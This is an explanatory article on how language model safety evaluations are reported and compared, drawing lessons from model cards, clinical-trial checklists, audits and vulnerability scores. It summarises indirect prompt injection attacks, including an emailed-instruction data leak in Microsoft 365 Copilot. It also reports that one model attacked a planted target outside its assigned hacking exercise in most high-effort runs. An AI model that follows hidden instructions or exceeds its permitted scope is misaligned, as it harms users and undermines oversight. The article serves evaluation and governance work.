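# Standard reporting formats for language model safety evaluations, and how regulators and buyers use them

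## What safety evaluation reports are and who reads them

A safety evaluation tests whether a language model can do something harmful, or whether someone can make it do so. Developers publish their tests in a model report, which many call a model card or system card, usually when they release the model. Government institutes and independent testers also publish reports. Regulators, buyers and others who took no part in the testing rely on these reports to decide what to do about the model.

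Many of those decisions involve comparing published results. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published results on indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or email that an AI agent (a model working through a task with tools) will read on another person's behalf. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra, also with 15 tries. Both companies used attacks from the same outside firm, Gray Swan. From these figures, Astra appears about four times as easy to hijack as Claude Opus 5.

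The numbers do not support that conclusion, because the two tests used different attacks. Anthropic's test drew on attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's used 1,810 attacks from the first quarter and April. One older model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, appears in both cards, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. That seven-point difference is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. The later attacks may be harder, but OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of them, so part of the difference could come from the model. Readers cannot correct for the difference by scaling Astra's figure down, because new attacks may not affect every model equally. Anthropic sets aside its own result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because the competition that supplied the attacks had included that model.

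To compare Opus 5 with Astra, a reader would need to know which attacks each company used, which models the attackers had practised on, the exact version and settings of each model, which safeguards were on, how many tries the attacker had, and what counted as a success. The definition of success alone can change a result greatly. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on coding tasks with an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. Either figure can correctly be called the attack success rate. When Anthropic added a filter that inspects incoming material for injected instructions, the rates fell to 0.18% of attempts and 10% of scenarios.

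### The kinds of test

Most published results come from one of four methods. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that other people can repeat it on other models. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to try to get forbidden behaviour out of it. In an agent test, evaluators give the model tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, and check both what it does with them and what it writes. A human uplift study is a controlled trial of people with and without a model's help. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example in which one group attempts steps in the synthesis of a pathogen with a model's help and another group has only web search. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of what the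 model adds.

Tests that use the same method can measure different things. Some measure capability, meaning the most a model can do. Evaluators running these tests try to get the best performance they can through prompts, tools or further training, and they prefer a model without its safeguards. Other tests measure how well the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) hold up against someone who wants harmful help. A third kind measures the model's own tendencies, such as whether it lies, cheats or exceeds its permissions when it has the opportunity and nobody is attacking it. Developers usually report these tests under the heading of alignment.

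One of OpenAI's tests of Astra shows why readers have to distinguish between results about capability, tendencies and safeguards. OpenAI took very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test software, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise by legitimate means 1.3% of the time. Astra's 1.3% solve rate measures capability, while the two models' rates of attacking the planted target measure tendencies. None of these results measures safeguards, because OpenAI switched off its protections against cyber misuse for the exercise.

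A low score also means different things on safeguard tests and capability tests. A low attack success rate on a safeguard test suggests that the protections work, provided the attackers were competent. On a capability test, a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's abilities and the model was not simply refusing. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that readers of model reports may be unable to tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or a lack of effort by the evaluators. It adds that reporting only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them.

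### Who writes the reports and what the readers decide

Developers write the reports that accompany a model's release. They have the fullest access to the model and also a product to sell. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models, as do non-profits such as METR, which studies autonomous capabilities, and SecureBio, which studies biological capabilities.

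A test by an outside evaluator is not necessarily thorough. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's work on Astra before release. SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. Evaluators and developers also work together. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who work at Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK institute and CAISI, report on a public competition in attacking agents in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Such collaboration combines knowledge of the models with knowledge of the attacks, but it also means readers have to check whether an evaluation described as independent really is.

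Developers are the first to act on the results. They test, fix and test again before deciding whether to release the model. Outside the company, each kind of reader has a different decision to make.

A regulator has to judge whether a developer has done enough to justify releasing a model or keeping it in use, and whether to ask for more evidence. A table of scores helps only a little unless the developer also explains what each score implies about the risk and which result would have led to a different decision. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need thorough documentation to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough.

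Buyers choose a product for a particular use and under particular restrictions, so the results that matter most to them are those for the product as sold. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts when the model used extended reasoning without safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest protections on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic adds that the product in which it ran the test, Claude Cowork, never operates without safeguards, so customers cannot buy the version that produced the 3.70% figure. Buyers also need to know how many tries the tested attacker had. VentureBeat, writing for corporate security teams, cited results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A company whose agent reads mail from strangers all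 day should probably plan around the figures for repeated tries.

A developer building on someone else's model will provide part of the protection, so it is useful for them to see how much each layer of protection contributes. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when the model must ask the user before acting. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A developer who leaves the policy out therefore loses much more protection with Sol than with Astra.

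Researchers ask whether the result is right and how to improve the test. They want the test items, the instructions to the grader and, where safe to share, the model's answers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of three developers' reports from that spring, argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts find weaknesses in the methods.

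Because these readers differ so much, evaluators can avoid much confusion by stating whom they ran a test for. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to begin with the purpose of the evaluation and the context of use the results apply to. A test that imitates an ordinary user asking once and one that imitates a criminal asking in hundreds of ways can both be sound, but they can't replace each other.

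### What people mean by a "format"

People who call for a standard format can mean quite different things. Often they mean a document with fixed headings that an author fills in and a person reads. McCaslin and colleagues provide one, a three-page template for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. With such a template, readers know where to look for a given fact and notice when it is missing.

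Engineers may instead use "report" to mean a machine-readable record. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, for example, is an entry in a database of test results. It covers 995 adversarial prompts and 81 tested systems, and includes responses to individual prompts. An analyst can use these responses to recompute an average or find the prompts on which two models differ, without trusting anyone's summary. But someone still has to explain in prose why the prompts are a fair test, because the responses alone do not show this.

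Executives and officials often want something shorter, either a grade or an opinion. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. A judgement like this can take into account evidence that doesn't appear in any table. However, readers cannot tell how much weight each piece of evidence carried, and they cannot reconstruct the detailed records from which an evaluator derived a grade.

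McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard so that third parties can use it to score reports. The score measures how fully a developer has documented its tests, so a procurement officer who took a high score for a safety rating of the model would be badly misled.

Strictly speaking, a reporting format is a fixed set of fields, with rules for filling them in, that every report on the same kind of test uses. The fields can appear in a document, a record or both. A grade can supplement the fields but cannot replace them.

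### A good report, a good test and a safe model

McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying tests, so a well-documented test may still be weak.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study by Chu and colleagues that used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, sorted by the rules of major AI providers. Chu and colleagues had found that attacks in the political activities category worked more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two was plainly allowed. In another category, a "harmful" prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Some of the attacks counted as successful were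 therefore cases where models answered questions they were allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues could establish this because Chu and colleagues had published their prompts, which is a strong argument for good reporting even when the test is poor.

Developers sometimes find faults in the tests themselves. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI explains in a note that it traced the model's score of 0.868 for handling hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies permit. Without the note, readers would have blamed the model for a defect in the test.

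A test can also be too easy, even if it is clearly described and free of such errors. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a perfect score of 1.000 for Sol on known injection attacks delivered through connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The attacks in Anthropic's test succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 tries. OpenAI had accurately labelled its test as one of known attacks, but a buyer who took the 1.000 to mean that Sol was immune to injection attacks would have been wrong. By the time of the Astra card, OpenAI had retired the test because recent models were scoring at the top of its scale.

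A test can also be valuable but impossible for outsiders to assess, and this is common enough to worry McCaslin and colleagues. They mention a controlled trial that Anthropic ran for its Claude 4 report to test whether the model helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. Such a trial can provide much better evidence than a quiz, but its value to outsiders depends on whether they can examine how Anthropic ran it.

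The safety of a model is separate from the quality of its tests. OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's own risk framework. If the finding is right, the tests worked and the model has a dangerous capability. Whether releasing it was acceptable depends on other evidence, about the safeguards and about how Astra tends to behave.

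That evidence is limited no matter how well OpenAI reports it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure we can learn much from test results about other settings. OpenAI similarly cautions that Astra's clean record in the hacking exercise does not establish that the model would stay within every boundary on a real network, because the test involved two planted services in unusually hard challenges.

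## What model cards, trial checklists, audit reports and vulnerability scores teach

A common format for safety evaluations can borrow from existing reporting formats. AI developers have written model cards since 2018, and medical journals have promoted a checklist for clinical trials since 1996. Auditors have standard formats for reporting on companies, and security teams have them for software flaws. These formats differ in what they standardize, who fills them in and whether anyone checks the result. For some of them, researchers have measured whether the reports got better.

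### Model cards and datasheets

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for datasets used to train and test AI models. A dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and what it is suitable for. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the datasheet has more than fifty questions. That paper provides full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a much shorter format for the rest, because answering every question for every dataset would have taken too many resources.

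Later in 2018, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, proposed a companion document for trained models. A model card would have one or two pages and nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are conditions that might change how well the model works, such as the age of the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting.

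The proposal's most important recommendation was that developers break their results down by these factors, alone and in combination, and give the uncertainty of each figure. An average can hide a serious failure. In the example card for a smile detection program, when the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Another example card compares two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The first performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated such words more evenly.

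The proposal let developers adapt the sections and made nobody responsible for checking them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended using cards alongside other measures, including third-party audits and adversarial testing.

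The practice spread mainly through Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that displays each model's card on the model's page. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

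| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they built the model, but few described how they tested it or where it fails. Popular models had fuller cards, but fewer than half of the top 100 had an evaluation section. Over time, training sections were becoming more common while limitations and evaluation sections were becoming rarer.

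The environmental section was rare but becoming more common, because training software wrote about 85% of these sections automatically and developers were happy to disclose the information when it took them no work. Test software could also automatically record much of what a safety report needs, such as the model version, the settings and the number of attempts.

More recent studies find more cards but similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but several of the categories most relevant to transparency appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download)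 in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields about safety. However, the safety sections often gave only general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe the test procedure, the failures observed or the attacks that weaken the model's protections.

Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship, within these 500 models, between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety. Coverage varied much more by developer, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. Counting terms is a crude way to measure documentation, but if user demand were enough to produce good safety documentation, the most popular models should have had noticeably more of it.

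A field can be filled in and still contain no useful information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a tool that turns a model's Hugging Face page into a structured inventory. Across 97,940 models, the description field contained something in 99.99% of inventories, but a meaningful description in only 211, or 0.22%. These figures reflect what the tool could extract as well as what developers wrote. The tool found no statement of intended use for any model, which is probably a fault in the tool, since Liang and colleagues found many cards with such statements. But anyone who scores reports by counting filled fields will also count meaningless entries, so a format needs a rule for what counts as an answer.

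Headings are easier to standardize than content. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that 84% of the section titles in 7,433 Hugging Face dataset cards matched one of the 27 titles Hugging Face had suggested. Shared headings make documents easier to search, but the text under the same heading may answer different questions in different documents.

There is little evidence on how model cards affect their readers. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups, possibly because the weeks after the change included Thanksgiving. Each card took only about 40 minutes to write. The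 experiment measured downloads, but a good safety report should sometimes persuade readers not to download a model.

### NIST's draft standard for documentation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to turn model cards and datasheets into a formal standard. In March 2025 it announced a project to write "zero drafts", which are full proposals for standards, and hand them to private standards committees. Documentation was one of the project's first two topics.

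NIST first considered covering whole AI systems, meaning a model plus the software that surrounds, limits and connects it. Its September 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), covers only datasets and models. NIST explained that describing a system involves many more choices, such as how several models interact, and that there was too little research and practice in documenting systems to standardise it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on systems (*The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*).

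The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), appeared in July 2026 and still leaves systems out. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes guardrail classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's output. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others, and they invite suggestions.

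This is a serious gap for safety reports. Refusal training changes a model's parameters, so its effects belong in the model's documentation. A filter that catches injected instructions leaves the parameters unchanged, so Anthropic's browser results, measured with its strongest protections on, describe a system rather than a model. Developers may add their own fields to the NIST template, but then each developer will put such results in a different place.

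The draft also requires little information about tests. Its core template for models has eight main fields, including one for evaluation, but only the field that identifies the model is compulsory. A developer could therefore conform to the core template without reporting any tests. A more detailed version, which NIST calls the default profile, recommends describing the evaluation methods and results, but leaves outside evaluations, performance under attack and the reliability of the results optional. It recommends an analysis of risks only if someone has already publicly documented harm from the same model or a similar one.

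Two of the draft's features would nevertheless suit a safety report well. The default profile allows a version number for the model and requires one for the document, so readers can tell whether a developer has corrected or extended the report since they last saw it. The draft also lets anyone write their own profile, which can add fields, set rules for filling them in and make optional fields compulsory. Safety evaluators could write a profile that requires the test results the core template leaves optional.

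NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and has said the next revision may be the final one. It will then pass the document to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards. INCITS/AI has to propose the document and the subcommittee has to accept it. The subcommittee's members can also rewrite it. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

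### Checklists for clinical trials

Readers of a clinical trial depend on details they cannot observe, such as allocation concealment, which means that the people enrolling patients cannot foresee which treatment the next patient will get. If they can, they may steer healthier patients towards the new drug and make it look better than it is. If a published trial doesn't mention concealment, readers can't tell whether the researchers neglected it or left it out of the article.

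CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, provides a checklist of items that a report of a randomised trial should contain. A group of researchers and editors published it in 1996 and has revised it several times. The 2001 version had 22 items. CONSORT also includes a flow diagram, in which the trial's researchers state how many people they assessed, how many they assigned to each treatment, how many dropped out and how many they included in the analysis. Readers can then see whether the analysis includes everyone who entered the trial.

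The researchers who ran the trial fill in the CONSORT checklist, and journals can require them to. By 2014, when *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* surveyed journals' instructions, more than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT. But endorsement can mean anything from publishing an editorial in favour, to recommending the checklist in the journal's instructions, to requiring researchers to submit a completed checklist with the article, as *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* explains.

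The best evidence on CONSORT's effect comes from a systematic review that compared trials in journals endorsing it with trials in other journals. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) describes the review's 27 outcomes: the 22 checklist items, four details of blinding (keeping patients or staff unaware of who gets which treatment) and a total score. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting*, a 2011 abstract of the review's results, covered 50 studies that had assessed 16,222 trials. Reporting was better in endorsing journals on 25 of the 27 outcomes, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven.

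The largest improvement was in allocation concealment, which trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to report (95% confidence interval 37% to 140%). This increase is relative, so if a quarter of trials in other journals reported how they concealed allocation, about 45% would do so in endorsing journals, and more than half would still omit it. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors...* also describes the gains as modest and reporting as still inadequate.

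Even these gains may not all come from the checklist. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had stricter editors and better-funded authors. The review also called the validity of the underlying studies questionable. Many of the journals only recommended the checklist, so the comparison may understate what a firm requirement could achieve. The review measured only what researchers reported, so it can't show how much the trials themselves improved.

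Safety evaluators can make their reporting items as specific as those in the trial checklist. A question about who could see the assignment list has an answer that a reader can find and judge, while "Describe your methods" invites a vague paragraph. The flow diagram is also easy to adapt to safety tests. An evaluator who attempted 1,000 attacks could state how many failed for technical reasons, how many the grader could not classify and how many were included in the final rate. Without these counts, a reader cannot tell whether an attack success rate of 5% is based on all the attempts or only on those that ran without technical or grading problems. STREAM already applies the checklist approach to chemical and biological tests.

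A completed checklist shows only that the researcher claims to have reported each item, so *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors...* set out to compare checklists with the articles they accompanied. A safety checklist should give the page number for each answer so that a reviewer can quickly make the same comparison, and someone should have the power to send back an incomplete report.

### Audit reports

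Audits separate a company's account of itself from an outsider's judgement of that account. In a financial audit, management prepares the financial statements and takes responsibility for them. An independent auditor then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair under agreed accounting rules. The auditor does not judge whether the company is a good investment, so a failing company can receive a clean opinion if it reports its losses properly.

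Auditors report on financial statements in one of four standard forms. An unqualified opinion means that the statements are fair in all important respects. A qualified opinion means that they are fair except for a specified problem. An adverse opinion means that large, widespread errors make the statements unreliable. If the auditor could not get enough evidence and the gaps might affect the statements as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion. The disclaimer is particularly relevant to AI, where outside evaluators often get limited time and access. Without it, an evaluator who saw very little has to either criticise the developer without proof or appear to approve of what they could not examine.

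Auditors also state how much work they did to reach their conclusion. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, then state that, in their opinion, the statements are fair. For limited assurance, they do much less, mostly asking questions and looking for odd patterns, and state only that nothing came to their attention suggesting that the statements are wrong. A reader who misses this difference in wording may treat a brief review as a full audit.

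Companies that buy online services often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report. It covers the supplier's controls, such as limits on who can access customers' data and systems for detecting intrusions. The supplier's management describes its system and asserts that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. An accounting firm then examines this assertion against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed as of a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures those tests found.

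Model reports mostly resemble Type 1 reports. Developers test one version of a model around its release, but they may later update the model, its filters or the product built on it. A buyer planning to use a model for a year would learn more from a report that repeated the same tests every month. At minimum, a safety report should date each test and list the later changes that would make its result out of date.

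SOC 2 also shows how a sound report can mislead readers who do not check what it covers. The supplier decides which services and optional criteria to include. A buyer who accepts the existence of a report as proof of security may be relying on an examination of a different product. An outside check of a safety evaluation could mislead in the same way if it covered only the developer's biological tests and the developer then advertised the model as independently checked.

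The *AI Assurance Report* template is one attempt to adapt the format to AI. Reviewers interview staff and examine materials such as code, data and test results, then rate the system overall and at each stage from its original purpose to monitoring after deployment. The template separates what the organisation had to provide from what the reviewers had to judge, and it requires the reviewers to list whom they interviewed and what materials they saw. The lowest of its four ratings means that the reviewers had inadequate access. This lets reviewers decline to judge, but placing it at the bottom of a quality scale is a mistake, because someone who averages the ratings would treat missing evidence as evidence of poor work. It would be better to report access separately.

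Audit results can also depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, plants were randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Factory emissions are much easier to remeasure than the risk from a language model, so the result may not fully apply to language models, but it is still good evidence that a report should disclose how the outside evaluator was chosen and who paid.

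AI auditors do not yet have an agreed set of rules, as financial auditors do, for judging whether an account of a model's safety is fair. An outside body can still confirm narrower facts, such as whether the developer ran the test it described on the model it named and reported all the results.

### Software vulnerability identifiers and scores

Security teams use two systems that people often confuse. The first, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier. The non-profit MITRE has run the programme since 1999 with US government funding. It authorises several hundred organisations, many of them software companies, to assign identifiers to flaws in their area. Each record names the affected product and versions and briefly describes the flaw. With a shared identifier, a company can check whether a researcher's warning, a supplier's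 update and an alert from its own scanner all concern the same flaw.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates how severe a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10. An international association of security teams called FIRST maintains it. The software company or the person who found the flaw usually assigns the first score, and others, including the US National Vulnerability Database, may publish a different one. The scorer chooses from fixed options, such as whether an attacker can strike over a network and how badly the flaw exposes confidential data. Version 3.1, which is still widely used, converts each choice into a number. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the calculation is:

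Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

Score = exploitability + impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, easily, without an account and without any action by the victim, gets the values 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of 3.89. If the attacker gains full control, each of the three impact values is 0.56, and the impact is 5.87. The total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8. If the victim has to click on something, the value for user interaction drops to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8. Scorers publish their choices in a short code next to the score, so anyone who disagrees with a choice can change it and recalculate.

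The most common criticism is that organisations use the score as a measure of risk, which FIRST warns against in its guidance. Risk also depends on whether attackers are using the flaw and what the affected machine does. A flaw rated 9.8 on an isolated test computer may be less urgent than one rated 6 that criminals are exploiting on a payment server. In 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made the more basic objection that neither theory nor data justified the formula. Judging one option worse than another does not establish that the two should be weighted in the exact ratio of 0.85 to 0.62.

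FIRST responded to some of these criticisms in version 4.0, released in 2023. It replaced the formula with a ranking of groups of flaws based on expert comparisons, and added labels showing whether a score accounts for current threats and the user's environment. FIRST also maintains a separate system that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Anyone designing a severity score for model failures could keep severity, likelihood of exploitation and the user's environment separate from the start.

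Language models fit the scheme badly because CVE records are meant for a distinct flaw in a known version that the supplier can patch. Models behave probabilistically, so an attack that usually fails on the first attempt may well succeed within a hundred, as with Claude Opus 4.5. CVSS has no field for the success rate over one attempt or a hundred. The closest field, attack complexity, can only be low or high, and is meant to describe obstacles in the target rather than success rates.

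Deciding what counts as one flaw is also hard. An attacker can reword a successful prompt in thousands of ways, and further training may block only some of them. Giving each wording its own identifier would make the list endless and almost useless, but if all of them shared one, developers could probably never mark it as fixed. Developers of hosted models can also change a model without telling users, so the rate measured last month may no longer apply.

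The scheme works better for flaws in the products built around models. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee, and if Copilot later used that email to answer a question, it could leak internal data without the employee clicking anything. The flaw was well defined, and Microsoft could fix it on its own servers. The identifier did not cover the wider tendency of language models to follow instructions hidden in what they read.

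Microsoft has also adapted severity ratings for reports of AI flaws. Its security team rates a prompt injection by what it lets the attacker do to another user, such as taking their data, and gives it a higher rating if the victim doesn't have to do anything. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has proposed a score for AI agents that combines CVSS with traits such as autonomy, memory and use of tools. Such ratings can help a security team decide which report to deal with first, but adding traits to a severity score does not solve the problem of unpredictable behaviour. A safety report should show the measured success rate, the number of tries and the possible harm in separate fields beside any overall score.

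### Features worth copying

| Feature of a safety report | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Results for each important condition, with their uncertainty | Model cards as proposed by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Compulsory fields for tests and limitations, with a rule for what counts as an answer | The empty sections found by Liang and colleagues and the placeholder text found by Erfan and colleagues |
| Version numbers for both the model and the report | The NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz |
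| Questions about specific details, with the page of each answer | CONSORT checklist |
| Number of attempts made, excluded and scored | CONSORT flow diagram |
| A reader with the power to reject an incomplete report | Journals that require a completed CONSORT checklist |
| The developer's claims kept apart from the outside evaluator's conclusions | Financial audits and SOC 2 |
| A way to decline to judge, with access reported separately from quality | The auditor's disclaimer |
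| A statement of how much checking took place | Reasonable and limited assurance |
| The date or period that the results cover | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 |
| A lasting identifier for each distinct, fixable flaw | CVE |
| The choices behind a score, published with it | CVSS |

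## The fields a safety report needs

STREAM is a good standard to work through field by field, because McCaslin and colleagues turned each field into a specific question and wrote an example answer to it. It grew out of a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, wrote in 2024 for judging developers' test reports. The three lead authors expanded the checklist separately, merged their versions and asked 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies for comments. They also had five people use a late draft to score two recent model reports, to see whether different readers would reach similar scores, and then clarified the wording.

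The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Three criteria concern the threat, nine the construction and grading of the test, three the elicitation, three the model's results, five the baseline and five the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives that apply only to certain kinds of test. For example, a report on a multiple-choice test doesn't need to describe graders. If a test uses another model as grader and has a human baseline, 23 criteria apply, while 19 apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline. The share of applicable criteria that each report meets is therefore a fairer comparison than the total number.

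Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller answer. For example, the minimum for human graders is their qualifications and employer, and a fuller answer adds their number and how the evaluator recruited them. A reviewer gives 1 point for the minimum plus all or most of the rest, 0.5 for the minimum alone and 0 for anything less. The reviewer scores each test separately but can apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks throughout.

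Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's designers published a human baseline in their own paper but the developer leaves it out of the model report, the developer gets no credit for it. This rule spares readers from searching several papers for the evidence behind one score.

The three-page template consists mainly of half-written sentences for the developer to complete. One part covers facts common to all the tests, such as the threat models, the model versions and the overall conclusion. The developer fills in the other part separately for each test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own example answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

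STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. It says most of its fields should suit other subjects, such as cybersecurity, but warns that red-teaming and human uplift studies need additional ones. In interviews with the STREAM team, people who had run uplift studies described the difficulties. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to choose substitutes. They may have to replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one, and a study lasting a few days may not show what a novice could learn in months. A report on an uplift study should explain each of these choices.

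### How other guidance compares

NIST's draft on benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, covers more subjects than STREAM. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run tests, though NIST also asked for comments from procurement specialists and others who use the results. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST had not listed a final version among its AI news by mid-November 2026.

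The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public bodies that test AI. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and gives third-party evaluators more detail, especially about elicitation. It covers automated capability tests but not safeguard tests, tests of a model's tendencies, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results. ISED wrote its reporting guidance for the same network, and that guidance applies to all kinds of evaluation.

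| Field | STREAM | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Measurement network's *Best Practice* | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Threat model, capability, and scores that would show its presence or absence | Evaluation objectives | Objective and exact definition of what the test measures | Purpose and context of use |
| Model and settings | Version, safeguards, attempts to bypass them, prompts, tools and limits | Settings and efforts to improve performance | Version, provider, safeguards, reasoning effort and prompts | Version, settings and prompts |
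| Test items | Number, format, origin and an example | Choice of benchmarks, including the risk that the model trained on them | Coverage, difficulty, quality and the same training risk | Content, language, date, and whether public |
| Grader | People or model used, instructions, and agreement with other graders | Scoring settings | Scoring method and checks against human judgement | Scoring method, instructions and human checks |
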